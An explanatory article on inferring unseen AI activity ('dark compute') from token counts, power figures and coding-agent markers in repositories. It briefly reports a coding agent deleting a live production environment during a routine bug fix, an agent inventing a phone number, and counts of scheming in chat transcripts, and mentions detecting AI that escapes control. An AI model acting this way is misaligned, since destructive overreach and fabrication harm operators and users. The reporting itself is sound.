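# Dark compute: inferring unseen AI activity from usage reports, energy figures and waves of software patches

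## What outsiders can and cannot see of AI activity

Dark compute is a working term for AI computation, and the work it does, inside private code repositories or the infrastructure of AI companies and cloud providers, where outsiders cannot observe it directly. The term has no settled definition. Outsiders here are people without access to the companies' own records, including journalists, academics, competitors and most regulators. They can still observe side effects. AI companies publish counts of the text their models process, data centres need grid connections, and software makers release security fixes. These quantities can change when the hidden activity changes, so people try to infer that activity from them.

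How much outsiders can infer about unseen AI activity depends on what traces it leaves and who holds them. A single ordinary task illustrates most of this.

### One bug fix and the records it leaves

Suppose a company's invoicing program rounds a tax figure wrongly, and a developer gives the problem to a coding agent, an AI system that edits, runs and submits code over many steps with little human input. The company keeps the program in a repository, which stores source code and the history of every change to it. The repository is on a hosting service such as GitHub, and only staff can open it. The agent runs on the developer's laptop, but its reasoning comes from a language model on someone else's servers. At each step, the agent sends the model some code and the results so far, and the model returns the next action. The model's provider charges for this text by the token, a piece of text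 that is often only part of a word. When the fix works, the agent saves it as a commit, a single entry in the repository's history, and opens a pull request, which proposes that the team merge the commit into the main version of the program. A colleague then approves the pull request.

| Who holds a record | What the record contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and employer (the user's machine) | Settings files, running processes, commands, the changed code | Nearly everything, if the agent runs in the cloud instead |
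| Repository host | The commit and pull request, account names, times, sometimes an agent's signature | Any sign of AI, if there is no signature |
| Model provider | A log entry for each call to the model, with token counts and often the text | What became of the code afterwards |
| Cloud operator | Which customer rented which machines, and for how long | The purpose of the computation |
| Electricity utility | The site's total power draw and the terms of its grid connection | Everything smaller than the site |
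| The public | A new version and its release notes, if the fix ships | Whether an AI had any part in it |

The last row is empty for an internal invoicing program. If the bug had been a security flaw in a product the company sells, the company would have released the fix as an update, and the flaw might have received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) sorts traces of AI activity by the access an investigator needs. Public repositories and incident databases are open to anyone. Network traffic is semi-open, because reading it requires a position on the network or a platform's cooperation. The most detailed traces, the logs held by the model provider and by the company using the model, are closed to anyone without inside access or legal process. An agent that a company runs in its own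 cloud account is "almost entirely opaque" to an outside investigator, who can only wait for a mistake such as an exposed log file. The scheme draws on a literature review and four expert interviews. It was designed for finding AI systems that escape human control rather than for counting ordinary ones, but there is little to dispute in its account of who holds which logs.

A test on a single workstation suggests that even an employer with full rights over its machines can end up with an incomplete count of the AI agents running on them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a detector for Windows machines, which was tested five times on 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads. A working agent holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but so does a software installer. Two simple rules that looked only at such behaviour raised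 an alarm for every "behavioural twin", meaning the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. The detector also checks which service the program is connected to, and it flagged none of the twins and caught every agent in most runs. However, for providers that share their delivery network with other websites, this check works only while the computer stores the address it last looked up, which is one to five minutes. About one scan in three caught an agent that worked on and off.

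The connection between the laptop and the provider is encrypted, so an observer on the network can see where the traffic goes and when, but not what it contains. One person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues called watching this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But developers everywhere now produce the same traffic for legitimate reasons, so heavy use alone proves little.

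The model provider has the fullest record of the bug fix, unless the customer has switched off the logging of inputs and outputs or had stored records deleted. Some providers let business customers do both, according to Bollinger and colleagues. The provider presumably still keeps the token count for billing, but it could not reconstruct the task later. Canale and Soulis point out that cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock sell access to other companies' models, and that intermediaries resell hundreds of models through one connection. The reseller may then hold the log, and two companies may count the same tokens in their totals. If a company instead runs a freely downloadable model on its own hardware, no provider has a log.

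A cloud operator knows its customers and its machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a regulator who has the same knowledge and wants to learn what the chips are doing. In principle, the regulator could find out by examining the workloads. Doing so without exposing the customer's secrets would take further technical work, such as developing chips that keep a secure log for later inspection.

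Electricity meter readings give outsiders the least detailed view of AI activity. A full rack of Nvidia's GB300 system holds 72 AI chips and can need up to 142 kilowatts, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. That figure is IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment draws. Cooling and other building systems need power too, and engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total power divided by IT power. With an illustrative PUE of 1.3, the rack would add 142 × 1.3, or about 185 kilowatts, to the meter reading. The reading does not separate chips from cooling or AI from web hosting, and a single bug fix uses too little power to detect. Utilities rarely publish readings for a named customer, but disputes make some facts public. Fortune (2025) reported a complaint in which Amazon alleged that a utility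 in Oregon had denied four of its data centres sufficient power. Outsiders can learn the location and the shortage from such a complaint, but nothing about the computing inside.

### What dark compute is not

Most dark compute is private for ordinary business reasons, so outsiders can see almost nothing of it even when nobody involved has anything to hide. An invoicing company, for example, would keep its code closed even if people had written all of it. The model provider owes its customers confidentiality, the cloud operator owes the provider the same, and competitors could use a list of who buys how many tokens.

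Of the phrases easily confused with dark compute, "dark GPUs" is the most misleading because it means nearly the opposite. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI computation. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) applies the phrase to chips that a company has bought but cannot switch on or fully use, mainly for lack of electricity. Amazon is the leading example. Internal emails reviewed by Business Insider showed that its cloud business, AWS, expected about $5 billion of Nvidia racks in August 2026 and around $3 billion a month after that, while some of its sites lacked the power to run them and some equipment waited in warehouses. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not establish that all the racks are idle, and Amazon defended keeping finished hardware close to where it will go as "best business practice". In Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, Microsoft's chief executive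 described the same risk of having chips in inventory "that I can't plug in". Chips in a warehouse compute nothing, so they are not part of dark compute, but they can inflate an estimate based on purchases.

*AI Dark Output*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, defines the economic term "dark output" as the work AI does that national accounts cannot currently measure. If a company that used to pay an outside firm $10,000 for a personnel service now does the same work in-house with $10 of tokens, measured GDP falls by $9,990. Dark output overlaps with dark compute, but the two are not the same. If a private agent does the work and its owner still sells the result at the old price, the computation is dark but GDP includes the output in full. Someone who writes free software with a chatbot and publishes both the code and the conversation produces dark output, even though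 the AI use is public. The firm's headline figure of about $1.5 trillion is the labour cost of tasks that current AI could plausibly take over or assist with, and SemiAnalysis itself warns against reading it as missing output.

"Shadow AI" refers to AI tools that staff use without approval, so the activity is hidden from the employer. The practice is common, and Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. If the developer in the example had used a personal subscription, the company's security team would have known less, but the model provider would have known just as much. The public cannot see an employee's use of AI whether or not the employer has approved it.

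Some operators hide their computing on purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses how inspectors might enforce rules on large-scale AI and lists ways to find undeclared clusters of chips, including visits to suspect sites, infrared satellite images and the paperwork of data-centre suppliers. It also treats an implausible cover story as a warning sign, such as a major AI company claiming to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Anyone hiding computing on purpose also has a motive to falsify its side effects. Ordinary commercial privacy creates no such motive, even if companies choose flattering numbers to publish. Estimates of dark compute mostly assume that nobody has faked the evidence, so they would be unreliable if someone had.

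### Capacity, volume, work and conduct

"AI activity" covers four quantities, and a good estimate of one can leave the next almost wide open.

Capacity is the stock of installed chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip at its rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, a compact number format that suits AI models. A chip with twice that rating counts as two. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics notes that the exact number of GPUs at AWS is unknown and cites a November 2024 estimate from the online forum LessWrong of 250,000 to 400,000 H100e for Amazon as a whole. That estimate is long out of date, but outsiders typically had to work with ranges this wide.

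Volume is the computation that the chips perform over a period, or the tokens they process. Published capacity figures can be much higher than the capacity online. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had 4.2 gigawatts of power under contract in August 2026 but 1.5 gigawatts online, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Mistaking the contracted figure for the online one would overstate running capacity by a factor of 2.8, and neither figure measures how busy the running chips were.

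Work here means completed tasks, such as a corrected tax figure. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could generate more than 5 million output tokens a day, at a cost of around $75. Those tokens might produce a few dozen finished bug fixes, or the agent might use them all failing the same test, and the bill would be the same. SemiAnalysis compares tokens with horsepower, which let people compare an engine's output with an animal's. Tokens don't allow that kind of comparison, because a million of them can yield junk or a usable legal document. The value of the work is even harder to infer from tokens, since it depends on how useful the result was.

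Conduct is what the systems did while carrying out their tasks. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at AWS was given a routine bug fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the production environment (the live system) and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. A tally of tasks would show only one bug fix. The incident became public because a service went down, but less noticeable lapses stay in the logs. In another case from the same paper, an agent made up a phone number when it should have asked its operators for the real one, and nobody noticed until someone read the logs.

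Outsiders can also learn how AI systems behave without learning how much they are used. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, examined more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system deceives its users or works around its instructions. That is a rate of about 0.4%, but it is a bad guide to the rate across all use because people post the conversations that startle them.

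Different groups need different estimates of dark compute. Climate researchers need to know electricity use, and therefore capacity and volume. Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan, lead author of a University of Cambridge report on the subject, complained that the lack of hard data "leaves policymakers and researchers in the dark" about the climate harms AI might cause. National statisticians already count spending on tokens but not the work AI does, and SemiAnalysis argues that recording the costs without the output can make a boom look like a bust. Regulators want to know capacity and have some idea of its purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that if one country invests heavily in computing and nobody can tell what it is for, fear and suspicion could drive its competitors to invest more.

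Corporate security teams need to know which AI agents are running on their company's laptops and what those agents did there. A national total of chips or tokens does not help them with this. In an IBM study of breached organisations, cited by Canale and Soulis, one in five reported a breach that involved shadow AI, and only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect its unapproved use.

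## How an indirect signal becomes an estimate

Every estimate of dark compute starts from an indirect signal, a public quantity that changes when hidden activity changes. An analyst then needs a rule for converting the signal into an amount of activity. Nearly all such rules are versions of one equation:

signal = background level + (coverage × conversion factor × hidden activity) + noise

Suppose someone wants to know how many loaves of bread the people of a town bake at home each week. Nobody keeps a record, but one shop shares its yeast sales. The signal is the 500 packets it sold last week. The background level is the number of packets the shop would have sold even if nobody baked bread, say 100 for pizza and home-made beer. Coverage is the share of the hidden activity that can affect the signal. If the shop's customers bake 40% of the town's home-made loaves, coverage is 0.4. The conversion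 factor is the amount of signal that one unit of the covered activity produces, here half a packet per loaf. Noise is week-to-week variation in sales from temporary causes, such as a late delivery.

Leaving noise aside, the equation can be turned round:

hidden activity = (signal − background level) ÷ (coverage × conversion factor)

With the numbers above, this gives (500 − 100) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5), or 2,000 loaves. An AI company's token count, a data centre's power figure or the number of security patches released in a month could replace the yeast.

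The analyst observes only the 500 packets. The other numbers come from surveys, experiments or judgement. The background level needs particular care because it is subtracted. If it were 450 packets instead of 100, only 50 would be left for bread, and an error of 25 packets either way in the background level would put that remainder anywhere from 25 to 75.

### How errors combine

Here, knowing a quantity to within a factor of 2 means thinking there is a 90% chance that it lies between half and double the best guess. The errors are assumed to follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of ratios, so half the best guess is as likely as double.

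Suppose the analyst knows the coverage, the conversion factor and the number of packets left after subtracting the background, each to within a factor of 2. Because the formula multiplies and divides these quantities, their errors are easiest to count in doublings, and each is uncertain by one doubling either way. If the errors are independent, some of them will usually cancel, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.73 doublings. Since 2^1.73 is about 3.3, the number of loaves is known to within a factor of 3.3, or between roughly 600 and 6,600.

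If the errors move together, none of them cancel. Three doublings make a factor of 8, so the range becomes 250 to 16,000 loaves. This can easily happen when all the inputs come from one place. For example, the analyst might get them by questioning people at the shop's counter. These are the shop's most loyal customers, so the analyst overestimates coverage. They are also keen cooks who use extra yeast in each loaf and make a lot of pizza, so the analyst overestimates the conversion factor and the background too. All three errors lower the estimate of loaves.

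The rule for independent errors also works when the factors are unequal. The analyst takes the natural logarithm of each factor, squares the logarithms, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum and raises e to that power. If two inputs are accurate to within a factor of 1.2 and the third to within a factor of 5, the result is accurate to within a factor of 5.1. Removing all error from the two better inputs would only reduce that to 5. An analyst with limited time should therefore work on the worst input, even if the others are easier to refine.

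### Ranges that more data cannot narrow

Collecting more data reduces only some kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 households in the town whether they bake. Only 800 answer, and 30% of those say yes. Because the 800 are a sample, the 30% has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way (at the usual 95% level). If the researcher asked 100,000 households and 80,000 answered, the sampling error would fall to about 0.3 points.

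If none of the silent households bake, the share for the whole town is 0.8 × 30%, or 24%. If all of them do, it is 44%. The answers are compatible with every value in between, and even a survey a hundred times larger would leave the same 20-point gap if the rate of silence stayed the same. The economist Charles Manski built a branch of econometrics called partial identification around such ranges. The set of values that the evidence cannot rule out is called the identified set.

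The yeast estimate has the same limitation. If the analyst knows only that coverage lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the identified set runs from 1,000 to 4,000 loaves. Ten more years of sales figures would average out the noise but would not narrow that range, because they contain no information about other shops. Only a different kind of data, such as sales from a second shop, or an added assumption would narrow it. Manski warns that stronger assumptions give narrower but less believable answers.

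An identified set also differs from a 90% interval because it assigns no probabilities to the values inside it, so it gives no reason to think the middle is more likely than the ends. The factor of 3.3 above does rely on probabilities, because it depends on the judgement that extreme errors rarely coincide. If the analyst knew only that each of the three inputs lay between half and double its best guess, the identified set would be the full 250 to 16,000 loaves.

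### Levels and trends

An analyst can often work out how fast something is growing without knowing how much of it there is. If the shop's sales rise from 500 to 900 packets and the background stays at 100, the packets used for bread have gone from 400 to 800, so baking has doubled. This holds whether coverage is 10% or 90%, as long as it is the same in both years, because constant coverage and a constant conversion factor both cancel out of the ratio. The background does not cancel, so an analyst who forgot to subtract it would report growth of 80% instead of 100%.

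The estimate goes wrong if coverage changes and the analyst doesn't account for it. Suppose the town bakes 2,000 loaves every week, but two rival shops close and their customers move to the shop with the sales data, raising its coverage from 0.4 to 0.9. That shop now sells 0.9 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 900 packets for bread, plus the usual 100, so its sales double from 500 to 1,000. An analyst who still assumes a coverage of 0.4 will calculate 900 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5) = 4,500 loaves and wrongly conclude that baking has more than doubled.

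Slower drift is harder to notice and can distort an estimate as much. If coverage grows by 10% a year, flat activity will appear to have risen by 61% after five years. Sales figures alone are not enough to distinguish this from a real increase.

### Measuring hidden output by electricity

Economists have tried this kind of inference on whole countries, and critics have had three decades to find its faults. When the Soviet bloc broke up, official statistics showed output collapsing. Some of the collapse was real, but firms were also hiding production to escape taxes and licensing rules. In a 1996 World Bank paper, *Integrating the Unofficial Economy into the Dynamics of Post-Socialist Economies*, Kaufmann and Kaliberda tried to measure this hidden production from electricity use.

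They assumed that electricity consumption and total output move together, whether or not anyone reports the output. In economists' terms, the elasticity is close to one, meaning that 1% more output takes about 1% more electricity. For Ukraine, they started from an unrecorded share of 12% in 1989, because earlier research on the Soviet "second economy" had put it at 10 to 15%. With total output set at 100, recorded output was 88. They then moved the total in line with electricity use and the recorded part in line with official GDP. The difference between the two was their estimate of the unrecorded economy.

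| Year | Total output (from electricity) | Recorded output (official GDP) | Unrecorded output | Unrecorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 12.0 | 12.0% |
| 1991 | 98.8 | 73.3 | 25.5 | 25.8% |
| 1992 | 92.7 | 60.5 | 32.2 | 34.7% |
| 1994 | 75.4 | 38.9 | 36.6 | 48.5% |

By 1994, on this reckoning, almost half of Ukraine's economy was off the books. (The paper's own growth rates for electricity give a slightly lower total for 1994, 74.7, which would make the share 48.1%.)

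In the general equation, electricity is the signal and the power used by recorded production is the background. The background made up 88% of the signal at the start. Coverage is the share of hidden production that runs on metered electricity, and the conversion factor is the electricity used per unit of output.

Kaufmann and Kaliberda knew that the conversion factor might change. Half-empty factories still need lighting, machines deteriorate without maintenance, and people may switch from gas heating to electric. These raise electricity use per unit of output and make the hidden economy look larger than it is. Higher prices, better equipment, a shift away from heavy industry and unreported electricity use have the opposite effect. Kaufmann and Kaliberda judged that these effects roughly cancelled out, and that any remaining bias made their estimates too low.

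They also tried two other scenarios. One used an elasticity of 0.9 for central and eastern Europe, 1 for the Baltic states and 1.15 for the rest of the former Soviet Union. The other assumed that the non-Baltic former Soviet countries had become 5% less efficient in their use of electricity, and central and eastern Europe 5% more efficient. These scenarios put Ukraine's hidden share in 1994 at 45.7% and 44.3%, respectively. Surveys gave some support, as private firms in Ukraine put their unofficial activity at 47 to 59% of the total between 1993 and 1995. But Kaufmann had worked on those surveys too, and the samples differed from year to year. They ask readers to treat their figures as "orders of magnitude".

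### The starting share

The method measures change, so the level depends on the share assumed at the start. The whole calculation fits in one line, with recorded output and electricity use both expressed relative to their starting values:

hidden share now = 1 − (1 − hidden share at the start) × (recorded output ÷ electricity use)

For Ukraine this is 1 − 0.88 × (0.44 ÷ 0.75), or about 48%. Kaufmann and Kaliberda claimed that a starting share of 8% or 16% would make little difference. They were right about Ukraine, where recorded output fell so far that the formula still gives 46% and 51%.

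In Uzbekistan, by contrast, recorded output and electricity use fell by similar amounts, so the fraction in the formula is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the starting assumption. A starting share of 12% gives about 10% for 1994. Alexeev and Pyle (2003), in *A note on measuring the unofficial economy in the former Soviet Republics*, objected that a uniform starting share ignored large differences between the republics and was probably too low. Their own starting share for Uzbekistan, derived from surveys of Soviet émigrés, was 32.8%. With the same electricity data, it gives about 31%, three times the original estimate. A commentator on an early application of the method had already found the low Uzbek figure hard to believe, because the country had been a centre of unofficial trading before the reforms and visitors reported that it still was.

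*Estimating the Size and Growth of Unrecorded Economic Activity in Transition Countries*, by Feige and Urban, extended the calculation to 25 countries and to 2001. Estimates of size were highly sensitive to the starting share, and for many countries they were negative, which is impossible. With a starting share of 12%, the result drops below zero once recorded output has outgrown electricity use by about 14%. This can happen when an economy replaces old machinery, even if people hide as much activity as before. Better starting shares did not eliminate all the negative values. Feige and Urban concluded that estimates of size were unreliable but that growth rates were still usable.

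### The drifting conversion factor

Hanousek and Palda (2004), in *Mission Implausible III*, rejected even the growth rates. A trend is reliable only if the conversion factor stays constant, and in countries moving from central planning to markets it did not. Czech iron and steel production fell from 21 million tons in 1990 to 6 million in 1997. Households replaced coal stoves with gas and electric heating, which raised electricity use, and bought dishwashers and computers. Household electricity prices did not change in some years and rose by 44% in 1998. The biases might cancel in one year and reinforce each other in the next.

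If electricity-based estimates of the hidden economy also reflect other influences on electricity use, they should respond to the weather. Hanousek and Palda tested this with estimates for the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. A one-degree fall in average winter temperature from one year to the next was associated with a rise of about 1.5 percentage points in the estimated hidden share of the economy. People use more heating in a cold winter, and the method counts the extra power as hidden production. This result concerns yearly changes, which the method's defenders had hoped to keep using. However, the test had only 26 observations, and a cruder version that compared levels found the opposite link.

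Evidence from more countries supports this. Lackó (1999), in *Do Power Consumption Data Tell the Story?*, examined 18 post-socialist economies, where electricity use per unit of output had changed by different amounts, and found that recorded changes in economic structure explained more of the differences than the hidden economy did. Lackó (2000), in *Hidden Economy*, applied her own rival method, which uses only household electricity use, to 20 countries. According to Hanousek and Palda, the original method shows Slovakia's hidden economy shrinking between 1992 and 1995, while hers shows it growing. For Poland in 1990, the original method gives 19.6% and hers gives 30.8%. Part of the Polish gap is probably due to definitions, because Lackó measured hidden output as a share of official GDP rather than of the total, and 30.8% of official GDP is 23.5% of the total. Different definitions cannot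 explain the opposite trends for Slovakia.

How much this matters depends on the size of the change. If Ukraine's hidden share had never risen above 12%, electricity use per unit of output would have had to rise by about 71% in five years to produce the published figures. Idle factories and broken machines might explain some of that, but even a 30% rise would leave a hidden share of about a third. Ukraine's unrecorded economy almost certainly grew, but the 48.5% estimate is unreliable.

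The Czech result is much more fragile. In Kaufmann and Kaliberda's table for the middle scenario, the hidden share rises from 6% to 17.6% over the same five years, and a drift of 14% would produce the entire increase. Czech energy use per unit of official output, counting all fuels, fell by 18% in that time. The fall does not explain the increase, but it shows that drift of the necessary size was quite possible. For any indirect signal, including those of AI activity, it is useful to calculate how much drift would produce the observed change on its own and then judge whether that much drift is plausible.

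### Repairs to the method

The most obvious repair is to leave out the countries where the premise clearly fails. Johnson, Kaufmann and Shleifer (1997) had data for Armenia and Kyrgyzstan but dropped both after World Bank economists advised that electricity and output had no stable relationship there. Power generation in Armenia had been enormously disrupted, and Kyrgyzstan had shifted heavily towards electricity. Leaving out such countries removes the worst cases, but it relies on somebody knowing about the problem, and it doesn't show that the ratio was stable in the 17 countries that remained.

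Others have tried to correct the ratio. One modified version first removes the changes in electricity use that prices, industrial structure and privatisation can explain. Feige and Urban ran into similar problems when they extended it. Onnis (2010) discusses a version by Chong and Gradstein that lowers the elasticity by 5% per decade in every country to allow for energy-saving technology. It too gives negative estimates of the hidden economy in several cases. Because the countries differed a good deal, a uniform correction is still a guess about each one.

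Analysts also can't measure the correct elasticity directly, because they would need to know total output, including the hidden part they are trying to estimate. Martel, Kashnikova and Kostin make this point in *Оценка доли теневой экономики РФ по потреблению электроэнергии*, a Russian-language study of Russia's shadow economy, and use outside estimates of the hidden economy to estimate the elasticity. This method is only as reliable as the outside estimates, which disagree. Feige and Urban (2008) collected the alternatives for 25 countries in *Measuring underground (unobserved, non-observed, unrecorded) economies in transition countries* and found a "disturbing lack of convergence".

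Researchers still use the method because the data are cheap and the arithmetic takes minutes. *The Shadow Economy in Cyprus* (Andreou, Andreou and colleagues, 2023) uses it alongside an estimate based on the demand for cash, and *Shadow Economy in the European Union* (Postea, 2024) applies it to EU countries. The economist Martin Weitzman, commenting on Johnson's paper in 1997, called this kind of methodology "a big, fat target" for critics, but he could see no good quantitative alternative.

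## From public repositories to private ones

Coding agents do some of their work in public repositories, where anyone can count the markers they leave, such as configuration files and signatures on commits. These markers could also help to estimate how much developers use agents in private code. The estimate requires that agents leave markers in public code, that the markers reveal a known share of agent use, and that private code resembles public code. An analyst could then divide the marked share of public activity by the share of agent use that markers reveal, and apply the result to private repositories.

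If 10% of public commits carry markers, and markers appear on half of the commits that agents take part in, then agents take part in 20% of public commits. If private code is similar, they take part in 20% of private commits too. This inference is weaker than the one from yeast sales to home baking, because some of the town's hidden baking affected the shop's sales, but nothing that happens in a private repository changes the number of markers in public ones. With no data from private code, the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that agents are used there as much as in public code.

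### How researchers detect agents

The premise that agents leave markers is easy to confirm. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) catalogue these markers in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. Their search of GitHub in October 2025 returned about 2.7 million commits with an address that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses to sign its work. Such markers were almost absent before agents became common, so the background level is close to zero. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects, and its detection methods matched no pull requests in the first quarter of 2024.

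| Marker | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Commit signature | A line naming Claude as co-author | Agents that never sign, developers who switch the signature off, and developers who commit the agent's work themselves |
| Pull-request trace | A branch name starting with "codex/", or a "codex" label | Agents that don't open pull requests, and developers who change the prefix or remove the label |
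| Configuration or guidance file | CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which hold instructions for agents | Developers who keep these files on their own machines or in a separate repository |

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, used such markers to survey 128,018 GitHub projects. They looked for 63 agents, using 93 rules for file names, 79 for commit authors, 20 for branch names and 4 for pull-request labels. Some agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, mark their pull requests but not their commits. For these agents, the researchers counted every commit by the pull request's author as AI-assisted, even though a person might have written some of them.

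False alarms were rare. Two researchers checked each item in samples of about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests. They found eight clear errors among the commits, one among the pull requests and none among the files, plus about 30 borderline cases. They had already dropped a rule that treated a file named CONVENTIONS.md as a sign of an agent called Aider. Aider's website recommends putting instructions in a file with that name, but many projects use it for notes to human developers.

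A marker is therefore good evidence that someone used an agent. No similar check can measure how much agent use the markers miss, because nobody has a list of unmarked agent commits to check against.

### What the markers miss

The gaps are large even in projects known to use agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics* reports that in the October 2025 data, more than 40% of projects with markers had none at commit level. An estimated 20% of projects with agent guidance or configuration files kept all of those files out of their commits. The researchers could detect those projects only because the list of files that Git, the software that tracks changes, is told to leave out is usually public.

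*Agentic Much?* uses the overlap between files and commits to estimate how many adopters have no visible marker. In February 2026, 15,467 projects had agent files or had listed them for exclusion, and 61% of these also had marked commits. Of the 112,551 other projects, 12,951 had marked commits. Counting only visible adopters gives 28,418 projects, or 22.2% of the sample. But if marked commits also appear in 61% of adopters among the other projects, those projects include 12,951 ÷ 0.61, or about 21,200 adopters, which raises the total to 28.7%.

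This correction assumes that commit markers are as common among adopters without agent files as among adopters with them. If developers who hide their files also tend to switch off signatures, the true figure is higher than 28.7%. If many projects have old agent files but no longer use agents, the 61% understates how well commit markers work, and the correction is too large. To test for the second problem, Robbes and colleagues took the 500 projects whose share of marked commits had dropped to zero from the highest levels. Half had added or changed an agent file since the drop, so that half had probably not given up agents.

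The newest measurements come from Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*. They surveyed the older projects again in April 2026 and added 12,794 projects created after August 2025.

| Projects | Date | Visible adopters | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | February 2026 | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| Older | April 2026 | 26.5% | 32.9% |
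| Created after August 2025 | April 2026 | 71.8% | 76.2% |

The gaps had changed too. Among projects with agent files, 27% of the new ones had no marked commits, compared with 35% of the older ones. The share that kept all their agent files out of the repository was 20% for new projects and 16% for older ones.

These adoption rates overstate how common agents are in new projects generally. The survey included only projects with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. An agent can help a project reach 100 commits within a few months, so projects that use one are probably more likely to be included. The rates also can't fall much, because a project counts as an adopter if it has even one signed commit since January 2025.

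A project's adoption of AI is also different from the share of its work that involves AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that 17% of pull requests in the repositories it covered had traceable AI use by the end of the study period. The true share is presumably higher, but the 61% cannot be used to correct it, because that is the share of projects with at least one marked commit, and such a project can have hundreds of unmarked ones.

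There is indirect evidence that unsigned agent commits are common. The median commit without an AI marker added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues found it implausible that people had started writing so much more, and suspected that many of these commits came from agents. The increase could also have occurred because young projects grow in bigger steps, but project age would then have to affect human commits much more than AI-assisted ones, since the median marked commit rose only from 30 lines to 42.

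### From a marked share to a range

Suppose that 80% of coding activity is private, 10% of public activity carries markers of agent involvement, and the markers give no false alarms. If nobody knows how much the markers miss, agents could be taking part in anywhere from 10% to 100% of public activity and from 2% to 100% of all activity.

If markers catch exactly half of use, public use is 20%. Public activity is a fifth of the total, so it contributes 4 percentage points to overall use. Private activity could contribute 0 to 80 points, so the identified set for overall use is 4% to 84%.

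Narrowing the estimate further requires an assumption about private code. The table shows the effect of several such assumptions, first with a catch rate of exactly half and then with a catch rate known only to be between a quarter and three quarters.

| Assumption about private code | Overall use if markers catch half | Overall use if markers catch 25–75% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4–84% | 3–88% |
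| Use is at least as common as in public code | 20–84% | 13–88% |
| Use is also at most twice as common | 20–36% | 13–72% |
| Use is equally common | 20% | 13–40% |

Assuming that private use is at least as common as public use raises the bottom of the range but does not change the top. Limiting private use to at most twice the public rate narrows the range much more, from 64 points to 16 in the middle column. This limit is harder to defend, because public repositories contain no information about how far private use could exceed public use. With the less certain catch rate, the same limit still leaves a range of 59 points.

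### Is private code like public code?

Agent use is likely to be higher in private code, partly because agents are expensive and companies often pay for their staff, while many open-source developers pay for their own subscriptions. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics* cites testimonials that spending more than $1,000 per developer per month can be worthwhile. Robbes and colleagues judge in *Agentic Much?* that adoption is probably higher in private industry than in open source.

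They looked for signs of this in the public repositories of 20 large organisations, where adoption measured by agent files was about 42% higher than average in relative terms. Among newer projects, however, the organisations' adoption rate was about 60%, the same as for new projects as a whole. Public repositories are also a poor guide to what these organisations do internally.

Agent use may be lower in private code than in public code if the private code is older. In February 2026, 26% of the youngest tenth of public projects had agent files, compared with 8% of the oldest tenth. A company that mostly maintains old software might therefore use agents less than the average public project does, even with a generous budget.

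The mix of old and new projects matters even if private projects resemble public ones of the same age. The April survey found visible adoption of 72% in new projects and 26% in older ones. At those rates, overall adoption would be 31% if a tenth of private projects were new and 49% if half were. Outsiders don't know which mix is closer, and even if they did, they would still have to convert a share of projects into a share of activity.

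### A direct look at one company

A few companies have shared internal data with outsiders. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the private GitHub history and AI-tool logs of a mid-sized business software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Staff had AI coding tools with no limit on tokens.

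The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI. The labelled share rose from almost nothing to about 90% by the end of the period, more than five times the 17% in the public repositories of AI organisations. Poor detection alone could explain the difference only if less than a fifth of AI use in those public repositories were detected. The companies differ and the periods may not match, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that private code resembles public code.

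Even here, the records were incomplete. Of 113 developers with no AI use in the tool logs, 36 had submitted at least one pull request labelled as AI-authored. Another 87 developers had done so before they first appeared in the logs. The logs covered only two tools, Cursor and Claude Code, while the label could also cover other tools. He and colleagues could not observe how the company attached the label, so the label may have missed some AI-authored work or included work that was not AI-authored.

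To measure how much AI had increased output, they compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer started using AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This removes influences that affected everyone equally, such as a holiday or the new target, but not the effect of other habits developers changed when they adopted AI, such as working longer hours.

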